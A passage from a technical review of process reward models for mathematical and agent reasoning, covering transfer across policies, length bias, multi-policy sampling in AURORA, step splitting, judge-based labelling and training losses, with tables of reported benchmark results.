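Liu and colleagues print several examples of such errors. In one problem, triangle DEF has a right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7, and the task is to find DE. The sine of D is EF/DF, so the hypotenuse DF is 10 and DE is √51, or about 7.1. The policy wrote sin D = EF/DE and answered 10. The PRM scored the wrong formula at 0.90 and the final answer at 0.99. In another case, a PRM scored the last steps of a correct simplification of √242 at only 0.53 and 0.46. Liu and colleagues found such errors on both AIME24 and MATH. The PRMs had trained on problems from MATH, so unfamiliar problems cannot be the whole explanation.

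A PRM's small errors can compound when search selects at every step. Best-of-N makes a single choice at the end, but beam search with a width of 4 discards three quarters of the prefixes in every round. If the PRM has a 5% chance per round of discarding every sound prefix, it has a 40% chance of doing so at some point in ten rounds. The search can't recover from this, because it has only faulty prefixes left to extend. The surviving prefixes may also look less and less like the PRM's training data.

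This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found that best-of-N was usually the best method with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, while step-by-step search was better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. They describe the bad results as answers trapped in local optima, where the PRM scored each chosen step highest but the path led to a wrong answer.

### A length bias that may come from the source policy

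The two RLHFlow PRMs make a useful comparison because both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differ in the policy that wrote their training data. With the same target policy and the same budget, search with the DeepSeek version produced nearly twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) as search with the Mistral version. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data:

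| | Mistral data | DeepSeek data |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Average tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

The DeepSeek solutions are 41% longer and their steps are 25% longer. If a PRM learns that good steps usually have a certain length, it will favour that length in another policy's solutions, where length may be unrelated to correctness.

In one example, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, which is 2220. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by the Mistral version of the PRM, used 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains the digit 6. It wrongly claimed in one step that 220 is a multiple of 30, and the PRM gave the next step 0.87. When the DeepSeek version guided the same policy, it used 2,419 tokens, tried one number after another, and reached 2220. Both PRMs gave the final line 0.81.

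Liu and colleagues say only that the data may cause the bias. The source policies differ in more than length, and one example cannot show how often the PRM favors short answers. Some length bias also seems to exist regardless of the source. *CoLD* (2025) found that PRMs tend to score longer steps higher than shorter steps with the same content. It proposes subtracting a length penalty or training a separate model to estimate and remove the bias. The Mistral version has the opposite bias, so one correction may not suit every PRM.

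### Base model and label quality as rival explanations

All four PRMs that did well with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from Qwen2.5-Math models, and the three that did badly started from Mistral or Llama, so the starting model may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a PRM that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and was trained on PRM800K generalised better than PRMs that started from Mistral and Llama. This also weakens the case against PRM800K, since the GPT-4 solutions that had failed with PaLM 2 were useful to a model with more mathematical training.

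The labels differ too, because the Qwen team filtered its completion labels with a judge. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B started from the same model, so the starting model cannot explain a difference between them. Liu and colleagues compared ways of turning their scores into a final answer on MATH-500:

| Method | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8 | 87.6 |
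| Solution with the highest last-step score | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Solution with the highest minimum score | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| Answer with the largest sum of last-step scores | 87.0 | 87.6 |

With the Skywork PRM, picking the single best-scored solution did 2 to 4 points worse than taking a vote. Adding up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer avoided the loss, probably because one overrated solution then counts for less. With the Qwen PRM, the choice of method made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's filtering, which makes a high score more likely to be correct. But the two PRMs were also trained on solutions from different policies, so this comparison can't show whether the labels or the solutions explain the difference.

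The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence that labels matter, because it kept the solutions fixed and changed only the labels. The judge's labels were better for finding errors mainly on hard problems, while labels from completions did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The PRMs trained on Qwen solutions also lost to a majority vote when scoring a Qwen policy, so a PRM can do worse than majority voting even within one model family.

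### One source policy and five other agents

A PRM trained on a single policy can sometimes transfer well to others. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for agents, which are language models that act in an environment and receive an observation after each action. The tasks include shopping on a website, doing household chores in a simulated home and querying databases. The source policy was LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned on expert examples from three environments. It explored these environments with a tree search that often returned to promising states but also tried neglected ones. The reward model learned to predict the average outcome the search found from each state.

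Xia and colleagues then used the same reward model in best-of-5 for other agents on nine tasks, six of which were new to the reward model. The scores average how much of each task an agent completes.

| Target policy | One greedy attempt | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, without fine-tuning | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| AgentGen, a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | 38.6 | 44.4 |
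| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 19.2 |

Every agent's average score improved, and the strongest improved the most. This surprised Xia and colleagues, because researchers commonly assume that a reward model needs broad training data to suit different policies. However, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only agent outside the Llama family, fell from 80.0 to 48.3 on ToolQuery, where agents look up information with tools, though it improved on all the other tasks.

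The baseline here is one attempt without a reward model. The gains over it show that the reward model's choices are useful, but not how much performance developers lose by training it on data from another policy. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with a reward model trained on each agent's own attempts.

The reward model may transfer largely because different agents take similar actions. An environment accepts a limited set of commands, so two agents that reason in different words may still click the same button or open the same drawer, whereas two mathematical solutions seldom share their steps so exactly. When Xia and colleagues removed the agents' written thoughts from the reward model's input, the average score for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell only from 61.5 to 61.1. Removing only the observations gave 61.2. Removing both left little more than the actions, and the score was still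 58.3, compared with 52.7 for a greedy attempt.

Best-of-5 also made transfer easier because it compares finished attempts, where the difference between policies no longer matters. Xia and colleagues tested beam search only with LLaMA-3-8B models, so their results don't show whether the reward model could guide a different agent's unfinished attempts equally well.

This reward model transferred to new policies, but not to every kind of task. On mathematics and programming problems, which were unlike its training data, using it for best-of-5 selection changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +0.8 points.

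### Checks written as code

A program that recomputes a sum gets the same result whichever model wrote the sum. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses this property to build verifiers from short Python functions. A language model receives outputs labelled as right or wrong and writes several small sets of checks. It then revises the functions using the cases that a set got wrong, and repeats this 20 times, with a penalty for large sets. The final sets contain one to six functions. They judge whole outputs rather than steps, so they are closer to an ORM than to a PRM.

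All the labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the same checks, without any change, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Five models took turns at writing the checks. The two strongest sets of results were these, measured by F1 at predicting which outputs were right:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks, GPT-4.1 outputs | GPT-5.4's checks, Gemini outputs | Gemini-3.1 Pro's checks, GPT-4.1 outputs | Gemini-3.1 Pro's checks, Gemini outputs |
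|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling functions) | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the checks transferred with little or no loss. F1 depends partly on how many outputs are right, so small F1 differences between the two target models mean little. On ComplexFuncBench, where a model has to make a chain of function calls under several constraints, the losses were too large to dismiss. GPT-5.4's checks had improved by 55 points on GPT-4.1 outputs during the search. On Gemini outputs they were no better than the first draft, so even deterministic checks can encode habits of the model that supplied the examples.

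The method reduces this risk by first having a language model extract the fields the checks need, such as the final answer or the equations, so the checks don't have to parse each policy's style. During the search, simple checks for the presence of certain items became rarer, and checks of consistency and logic became more common. But format checks remained the most common kind, and a new policy may well format its outputs differently.

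### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 differ in style from ordinary models more than ordinary models differ from each other. They first write a long chain of thought, in which they try approaches, backtrack and correct themselves, and then write a short, orderly response. PRMs have mostly learned from solutions that look like the final response. A PRM that has rarely seen a mistake followed by its correction may score a useful detour as a failure.

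*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to score reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems. The scores for the two models largely overlapped on the thinking text and separated more clearly on the final responses. This is indirect evidence at best, because the test measured how well the scores separate two models, not how well they separate right reasoning from wrong.

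In a more practical test, Zou and colleagues used PRMs to choose training data. They had each PRM pick 1,000 of 59,000 long solutions by Gemini, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection.

| How the 1,000 solutions were chosen | AIME24 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 68.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 73.2 |
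| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, final responses only | 36.7 | 77.8 |
| Human curators | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| PRM trained on long chains of thought (7B) | 40.0 | 84.8 |

The Math-Shepherd PRM did no better than chance. Otherwise, the older PRMs ranked much as they do in ordinary search, and the best of them came close to the human curators. Zou and colleagues take the gain from scoring only final responses as confirmation that the mismatch in style is the cause, but the gain is one more problem on AIME24 and four more on MATH-500.

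The last row comes from their own PRM, which they trained on about 10,000 long solutions, each with its final response. Its step labels combine a judgement by GPT-4o with measures of how closely a step relates to the final response and to the step before it. A further label measures whether another model can solve the problem by following the solution's overall strategy. The improvement is large for a 7B model, but the labels and the training solutions changed together, so it is unclear how much the long solutions contributed.

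Older PRMs also gave some benefit in reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. Zou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length. It scored 89.6% on MATH-500 when rewarded only for right answers, 92.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was added, and 94.8% when their own PRM was added instead.

Results for choosing among finished answers are mixed. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to choose among answers by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found no benefit over a majority vote on three mathematics competitions. On AIME25, both methods scored 76.7% for QwQ-32B with anywhere from 8 to 64 samples. The style of the reasoning may be responsible, but when a strong model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, any PRM has few correct answers to choose from. *VersaPRM* (2025) reports a slight gain over majority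 voting on law questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, using a PRM trained on several subjects. PRMs trained only on mathematics did worse on these questions, which suggests that subject matter may be as important as style.

### Does the reward model need the same lineage as the policy?

A developer who cannot collect solutions from the target policy might start the reward model from the same model as the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that this matters for reinforcement learning but much less for best-of-N. The paper studied reward models that learn human preferences and score whole responses, so its findings apply to PRMs only by analogy.

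For best-of-16, they used 113 reward models of many origins to choose among responses by one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model's average score on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with its best-of-16 performance. For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The reward models that shared the policy's lineage led to similarly good results, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, up to 72.8, but training with them gave significantly worse policies. The Tulu and Instruct models are closely related, since both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

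Results also got worse when a reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the reinforcement learning prompts. Lineage had a stronger effect, which persisted when Malik and colleagues let the policy move further from its starting point. They do not establish the cause, but one possibility is that reinforcement learning keeps shifting the policy toward text that the reward model overrates.

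For PRMs, starting from the same model as the policy was neither sufficient nor necessary for useful search. The RLHFlow PRMs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but failed to guide that model, while PRMs that started from Qwen models guided it successfully. None of these search experiments trained the policy on the PRM scores. For such training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

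## How are solutions sampled from many policies and prompts?

Tan and colleagues start AURORA's sampling stage with N policies, L prompts and M questions with known final answers. They don't need worked solutions to the questions. The stage then goes as follows:

1. Insert question x_k into prompt p_j.
2. Give the result to policy π_i, which writes a solution y_ijk.
3. Store the question, the solution and the known answer a_k together.
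4. Repeat for every combination of policy, prompt and question.

In symbols, the dataset is the union over all three sets:

D = ⋃ᵢ ⋃ⱼ ⋃ₖ {(x_k, y_ijk, a_k)}, where y_ijk ~ π_i(· | p_j(x_k))

The sign ~ means the solution is one random draw from the policy. With one draw per combination, the dataset has N × L × M solutions. Five models, two prompts and 10,000 questions give 100,000 solutions, or ten per question and 20,000 per model. The dataset keeps wrong solutions because training a PRM requires examples of faulty steps.

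The questions come from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues' appendix lists policies with 8 to 72 billion parameters, two of which write long chains of thought. It also lists system prompts, which give a model its general instructions, and three question prompts, which present the problem in slightly different words. The training set has 690,000 samples.

All the policies sample at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.85. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 0.85. The first two add up to 0.95, so the model never picks the third.

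Moderate settings help avoid reasoning errors. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found in *Control the Temperature* that uncontrolled high temperatures make mathematical reasoning worse, because the model picks wrong continuations at sensitive points. But the cutoff also removes each policy's rarer choices. If a developer later runs one of the source policies at a temperature of 1 without a cutoff, that policy can produce prefixes that it could not have produced for the training set.

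### Conflicting descriptions of the mixture

Tan and colleagues describe five models and two prompt templates in the main text, but seven policies and three question prompts in the appendix. Their formula pairs every question with every prompt, but in the appendix they describe assigning a prompt at random. They also mention multiple samples there, while the formula has one draw per combination.

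These differences affect how many questions the PRM learned from. The table assumes that the 690,000 samples are complete solutions, with one draw per combination and nothing filtered out:

| Reading | Solutions per question | Questions needed for 690,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, each with both templates | 10 | 69,000 |
| 7 models, each with all three prompts | 21 | about 32,900 |
| 7 models, each with one random prompt | 7 | about 98,600 |

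With three prompts, random assignment covers three times as many questions as the full product for the same number of solutions. It is better if the prompts have little effect, since the full product's extra solutions to each question would then be close to repeats. The full product makes it easier to measure a prompt's effect, because every model answers the same question with each prompt.

A sample may also be smaller than a solution. Infly, the company behind AURORA, released a PRM called *Universal-PRM-7B*, and its model card includes code that scores one prefix at a time. If the training samples were also prefixes, and a solution had seven steps on average, the 690,000 samples would come from fewer than 100,000 solutions.

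The model card identifies the PRM's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the paper names inconsistently. The card mentions "diverse policy distributions" but doesn't name the source policies, the prompts or the size of the dataset. In early 2025, infly's repository held the PRM's weights and code but no training solutions, so other teams could not count the solutions or rebuild the mixture.

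### What changes with the model

Solutions from different models can differ in their mistakes, order of reasoning, length and layout all at once. On Ana's question, a small model might add 12 and 30 wrongly, while a larger one adds them correctly. Another might subtract the price of the pens from 100 dollars before dealing with the notebooks. A model that writes long chains of thought might first write 52 for the sum, then recheck it and change it to 42.

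*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) measured how recognisable these differences are by training classifiers to identify where a response came from. Most of the responses were to general chat prompts.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four model families | 96.3 | 25 |
| The same, with responses limited to one short paragraph | 93.0 | 25 |
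| The same, with responses in plain text only | 91.4 | 25 |
| Which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8 | 25 |
| Which of five temperatures, same model | 37.9 | 20 |

By this measure, changing the model family adds far more variety than changing the size within a family, and changing the temperature adds very little. However, the classifier remained almost as accurate when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response, so much of its accuracy came from vocabulary. Training a PRM on the same mistake in different words helps little, except perhaps by teaching it to ignore wording.

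Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models, when both were wrong, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time on one set of benchmarks. Models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so a policy set of only the strongest models may contain fewer kinds of error than expected for its size.

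Before sampling a large dataset, a developer can check whether the policies are likely to fail alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much the text of one model's answers helps to compress another's, after correcting for the characters that each model uses. It also measured how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, relative to chance. This score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When answers were compared by meaning instead, the scores were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. The relationship is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 once capability and similarity of meaning are held fixed, and Tieman and Markou did not train reward models on the outputs. Still, the check needs only sample answers,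 so it is an easy way to help choose policies.

### What changes with the prompt

A prompt can easily change the length and format of a solution, but a slight rewording is unlikely to change how a model solves the problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, had GPT-4o-mini write 100 programs for each of a set of Python exercises. With an unchanged prompt, at least one program was correct for 82.1% of the exercises. Giving the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", raised this only to 82.6%, and the programs remained about as similar to each other. Suggesting different ways to solve the problem raised it to 89.9% and made the programs clearly less similar.

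Wang and colleagues also tested adding different kinds of text to the prompt. Ideas relevant to the question helped most, rephrasings of the question helped less, and repeating the question word for word did not help. AURORA's three question prompts are closest to the rephrasings. Three solutions from one model under these prompts may therefore vary little more than three under a single prompt, whereas different models have different training and tendencies. This evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues studied how to choose among finished answers and used the prompts with one model at a time.

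Prompts can have a larger effect when they change the task. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whole mathematical proofs. Their prompts asked for a new proof, a rewrite of a reference proof, or the missing steps in an incomplete reference proof. Errors in the filled-in proofs were harder to notice than those in the new proofs. Removing the variety of prompts lowered the verifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 69.9%, while removing the extra generator models lowered it to 74.1%. But these smaller datasets kept only 32% and 39% of the examples, respectively, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

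Another option is to vary how a solution begins. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that, in two small models, varying the first token of the reasoning led to at least one right answer among several attempts more often than raising the temperature to 1.3 or 1.6. Its explanation is that later training makes models settle on one approach at the start, although they can still use others. AURORA's cutoff at 0.85 would tend to remove less common openings.

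### Splitting the solutions into steps

Developers often divide solutions into steps at double line breaks. This works if one model wrote every solution in the same layout, as with PRM800K, but not with several models that use different layouts. One model may put each of Ana's four steps in its own paragraph. Another may put blank lines around every equation, which produces fragments such as "The pens cost" and "4 × 3 = 12". A third may write everything as a single paragraph, so that the two correct steps and the wrong sum share one label.

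Uneven steps make the labels harder to compare, and they give the PRM a clue about which model wrote a solution. Tan and colleagues therefore ask a language model to split each solution into steps by meaning and return them as a JSON list. A program can then join the steps and check that they match the original text, ignoring differences in spacing.

The check matters because a language model that copies a solution may also correct it. If it changes 52 to 42 in Ana's third step, the judge will see a correct step that the source policy never wrote. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *PROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of solutions from twelve models. They removed all line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones between logical steps. It altered fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and they discarded those whose final answer had changed. Comparing the whole text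 is stricter, because the altered version of Ana's solution could still end in 48 dollars and pass a check of the final answer.

The released PRM needs solutions that are already split into steps. Its example code takes a list of steps and joins them with double line breaks. A developer with a new policy has to produce steps of a similar size, or the splitting alone will cause a distribution shift. Splitting by meaning is also awkward in beam search, because the end of each step has to be identified while the policy is still generating text.

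Tan and colleagues used a cruder rule for the long solutions in UniversalBench, the benchmark they built to test their PRM. They split the text at double line breaks and merged every five steps into one, so a chain of thought with 200 paragraphs becomes 40 steps. This makes long solutions manageable, but it ignores where an argument begins or ends. If a model makes a mistake in one paragraph and corrects it two paragraphs later, both may fall within the same merged step and share a single label. Tan and colleagues give this rule only for the benchmark, so it is unclear whether they split the long solutions in the training data the same way.

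### Choices that the formula leaves open

The sampling formula gives every policy the same number of solutions, but not equal weight in training. Suppose five ordinary models write solutions of 7 steps and two long-chain-of-thought models write solutions of 40. The latter two contribute 29% of the solutions but 70% of the steps. If the training loss is summed over steps, the PRM will mostly learn from their text unless the developer limits the number of steps per solution or gives each step in a long solution less weight. Related models can also skew the data. If three of five policies belong to one family, that family supplies 60% of the solutions.

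Adding a generator can even make a reward model worse. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained reward models to compare pairs of reasoning texts for programming problems. In one version, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote all the texts. In the other, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote half of them, and the number of problems stayed the same. The 7-billion-parameter reward model gave these accuracies:

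| Test | One generator | Two generators, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about programs | 62.6 | 55.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 88.6 | 81.5 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 99.8 | 89.4 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that a stronger generator produces clearer pairs, and that mixing styles dilutes the signal when the budget is fixed. The first test is biased towards the single generator because the same Qwen model wrote the test texts, but the single generator also did better on the other two tests. They had no version with Llama texts alone, so the loss could come from poorer Llama pairs rather than from mixing. In preference training, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that using nine generators instead of a single pair gave a modest benefit in three of four trained models. Even with nine generators, the results remained well below those with a judge's labels.

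Question difficulty determines how many useful mistakes the sampler collects. If every policy is right 95% of the time on an easy question, only one solution in twenty is wrong on average. On a question that no policy can solve, every solution is wrong and may contain few correct steps after the opening. Questions that some policies solve and others fail provide both mistakes and correct steps.

Suppose a strong policy is right 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and both write the same number of solutions. A PRM that only identified which policy wrote each solution, and always preferred the strong one, would rank a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. It would be useless for choosing between two solutions by the same policy, because it wouldn't check the mathematics. Judging by Sun and colleagues' classifiers, it is probably easy to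 identify which policy wrote a solution. A developer can remove this shortcut by balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each policy.

Prompts can create the same shortcut. Adding up the counts that Yang and colleagues give for their model-written proofs shows how closely the label follows the task:

| Task in the prompt | Correct proofs | Incorrect proofs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
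| Rewrite a reference proof | 6,394 | 825 | 89% |
| Write a new proof | 2,777 | 2,665 | 51% |
| Fill in missing steps | 657 | 1,653 | 28% |

A verifier could do fairly well on this data by recognising rewritten reference proofs. Balancing correct and incorrect proofs overall would not remove this pattern.

Balancing solutions by final answer also may not balance a PRM's training labels, which apply to individual steps. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Human experts then found an error in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection. A developer who wants a particular balance of good and faulty steps therefore has to label solutions before selecting them.

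The sampler will also collect many near-copies, especially on easy questions. Seven models with three prompts each would write 21 solutions to Ana's problem, most of them with the same four calculations. Removing every copy would reduce labelling but make common prefixes look as rare as unusual ones, so limiting the number of copies is a reasonable compromise. A developer should put all solutions to a question in either the training set or the test set, as Yang and colleagues did, so that the test set contains no near-copies of training solutions.

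## How are the mixed solutions labelled and the model trained?

Solutions from several models need a labelling rule that treats them all alike. Monte Carlo labels make this difficult because they depend on the completion policy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* avoids most completions but has a similar difficulty, because it computes each label from one model's probabilities for right and wrong answers. A judge decides directly whether a step is correct, so its label does not depend on a completion policy.

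### From repeated verdicts to one label

Tan and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the whole solution split into steps. It labels each step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, including those after the first mistake.

The judge receives each solution through several prompts, which vary the worked example or repeat the input, and gives repeated verdicts for each prompt. The label for a step takes two calculations:

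1. For each prompt, take the majority of the judge's verdicts on the step.
2. Average these majorities over the prompts.

If m_k(t) is the majority for step t under prompt k, and there are K prompts, the label is:

y_t = (1/K) Σ_k m_k(t)

Suppose a step skips some algebra, and three prompts lead to majorities of 1, 0 and 1. The label is 2/3, or about 0.667.

Running the same prompt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's answers. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, the majority of three would be right about 90% of the time. Using different prompts makes the label depend less on how any one prompt presents the task.

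Tan and colleagues tested the judge's labels on UniversalBench. They describe three prompts in the main text, but this comparison has four:

| Source of the labels | F1 on UniversalBench |
|---|---|
| Each of the four prompts alone | 75.6 to 76.9 |
| Majority vote across prompts | 76.5 |
| Average across prompts | 80.0 |

The vote did no better than the best single prompt, while the average beat it by 3 points. Part of this gain may come from the cutoff used to turn averages into verdicts, which is needed to compute F1. With three prompts, a cutoff of 0.5 would give the same verdicts as the vote, so the average can only do better with a different cutoff or with an even number of prompts, where ties are possible.

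The comparison measures the labels, so it doesn't show how much a PRM gains from training on averages. Averages probably help the PRM learn which steps are doubtful. A vote would give the step with skipped algebra a label of 1, the same as a step that received a 1 under every prompt.

### The loss and the training settings

Tan and colleagues train the PRM with a squared-error loss. For a solution with T steps, labels y_t and predictions r_t, the loss is:

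L = (1/2T) Σ_t (y_t − r_t)²

If the PRM predicts 0.8 for the step labelled 0.667, the squared error is (0.667 − 0.8)² = 0.0178. In a four-step solution, this adds 0.0178/8 = 0.0022 to the loss.

Like cross-entropy, squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, but it penalizes the PRM less when the judge mislabels a step. If the PRM gives a correct step 0.99 but the judge labelled it 0, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.61. As the PRM's score for that step approaches 1, the squared error approaches 1 while the cross-entropy grows without limit.

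Dividing by the number of steps also keeps long solutions from dominating. Each step counts for 1/14 in a 7-step solution and 1/80 in a 40-step one, so a model's weight depends on how many solutions it writes, not on how many steps they have. This holds only if each training sample is a whole solution. If the samples are separate prefixes, long solutions count for more again.

Tan and colleagues use a validation set to choose the cutoff between correct and incorrect steps, and they average their benchmark results over three training runs with different random seeds.

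Tan and colleagues apply a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to the released PRM's raw outputs, and the resulting scores can mislead users. If training has already matched the raw outputs to labels between 0 and 1, the sigmoid turns a raw output of 0 into 0.50 and 1 into 0.73. A score of 0.73 would then be close to the top of the scale, and a cutoff of 0.5 would accept almost everything. The example on infly's model card is consistent with this, since all five steps of a correct solution score between 0.727 and 0.738.

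The compressed scale preserves the order of single steps but can change the order of whole solutions when their step scores are multiplied. Zhang and colleagues found that the product or the minimum of the step scores works better than the last score for PRMs trained on judged labels. With this PRM, the product for the five correct steps is 0.21. A solution with two wrong steps, each scored 0.50, gets 0.25 and ranks higher. A developer can avoid this by using the minimum, or by undoing the sigmoid with ln(r/(1 − r)) before multiplying.

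### Showing the reference answer to the PRM

The judge sees the reference answer whenever it labels a solution. Tan and colleagues also show it to the PRM for a random half of the training samples. They call this *reverse verification*, because the PRM can work backward from the known answer to check the steps. Someone who knows that Ana gets 58 dollars in change can work out that she spent 42, which contradicts the 52 in step 3.

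For the other half, the PRM has to predict the judge's conclusions without the reference answer that the judge was given. If the PRM were always given the answer, it might learn to depend on it, and a developer with a new problem has no answer to provide. infly's code appends either the reference or a note that none exists to the question. The reference in the example is a full worked solution, so the PRM can compare intermediate results as well as the final number. This could help less when a policy takes a different route to the answer.

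The finished PRM gained little from seeing the answer:

| Benchmark | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| UniversalBench | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| ProcessBench | 73.7 | 74.3 |

AURORA's headline ProcessBench score uses the reference answer. The score without it differs only slightly, which is encouraging for using the PRM on unsolved problems. However, both scores come from the same training recipe, so they do not show whether reverse verification improved the training. Testing that would require a second PRM trained without reference answers.

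### What the judge misses

When Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels, the judge's labels led to a higher F1 on ProcessBench than completions did. The two halves of that score show where the improvement came from. These are averages over the benchmark's four parts, in percent:

| Labels used to train the PRM | Faulty solutions where it located the first error | Correct solutions that it accepted |
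|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 30.6 | 64.7 |
| Language model as judge | 31.1 | 96.6 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 41.7 | 89.8 |

The PRM trained on the judge's labels located errors about as often as the one trained on completions, but raised far fewer false alarms. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, the PRM trained on completions accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, probably because a completion policy often fails on such problems even when every step so far is right. The judge's labels avoid this error but make the PRM lenient.

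The judge is also lenient. Zhang and colleagues directly tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in both their work and AURORA, on ProcessBench. It accepted 93% of the correct solutions but located the first error in 46% of the faulty ones, and in 37% on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, located 82%.

The reference helps AURORA's judge detect mistakes, since a wrong final answer is a sign that the solution contains one somewhere. It helps less when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps. PRMs also often miss the errors in these solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that, on such solutions in ProcessBench, most public PRMs located the error less than 30% of the time, while their own 7B PRM located it 54% of the time.

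#### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues trained that PRM on solutions that passed their *consensus filter*, which requires the judge and the completions to agree on the first error. On Ana's question, the judge marks step 3 as the first error. If all eight completions from step 3 fail, the two methods agree and the filter keeps the solution. If one completion corrects the bad sum and reaches 58, the hard Monte Carlo label for step 3 is 1, the methods disagree, and the filter removes the solution.

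The released PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. In the controlled comparison, a PRM trained on the judge's labels alone scored 46.5, and filtering brought no clear improvement. The released PRM also trained on more data, about 1.5 million filtered samples instead of roughly 340,000, so the filter does not explain the whole difference.

The filter is less attractive for a mixed pool because it makes the training data depend on the completion policy again. It will tend to remove correct solutions that the completion policy cannot finish, as well as errors that it can repair. The correct solutions it removes are likely to include ones that take unusual approaches or solve hard problems, which a varied pool is meant to supply.

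Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels were much better than soft ones after filtering, while the averaged labels in AURORA were better than a vote. These results seem to conflict because soft labels measure different things in the two papers. A soft Monte Carlo label of 0.5 can belong to a correct step on a hard problem, and training on it teaches the PRM to doubt correct steps. A soft label in AURORA means that the judge's verdict depended on the prompt, which is at least a sign that the step is hard to assess.

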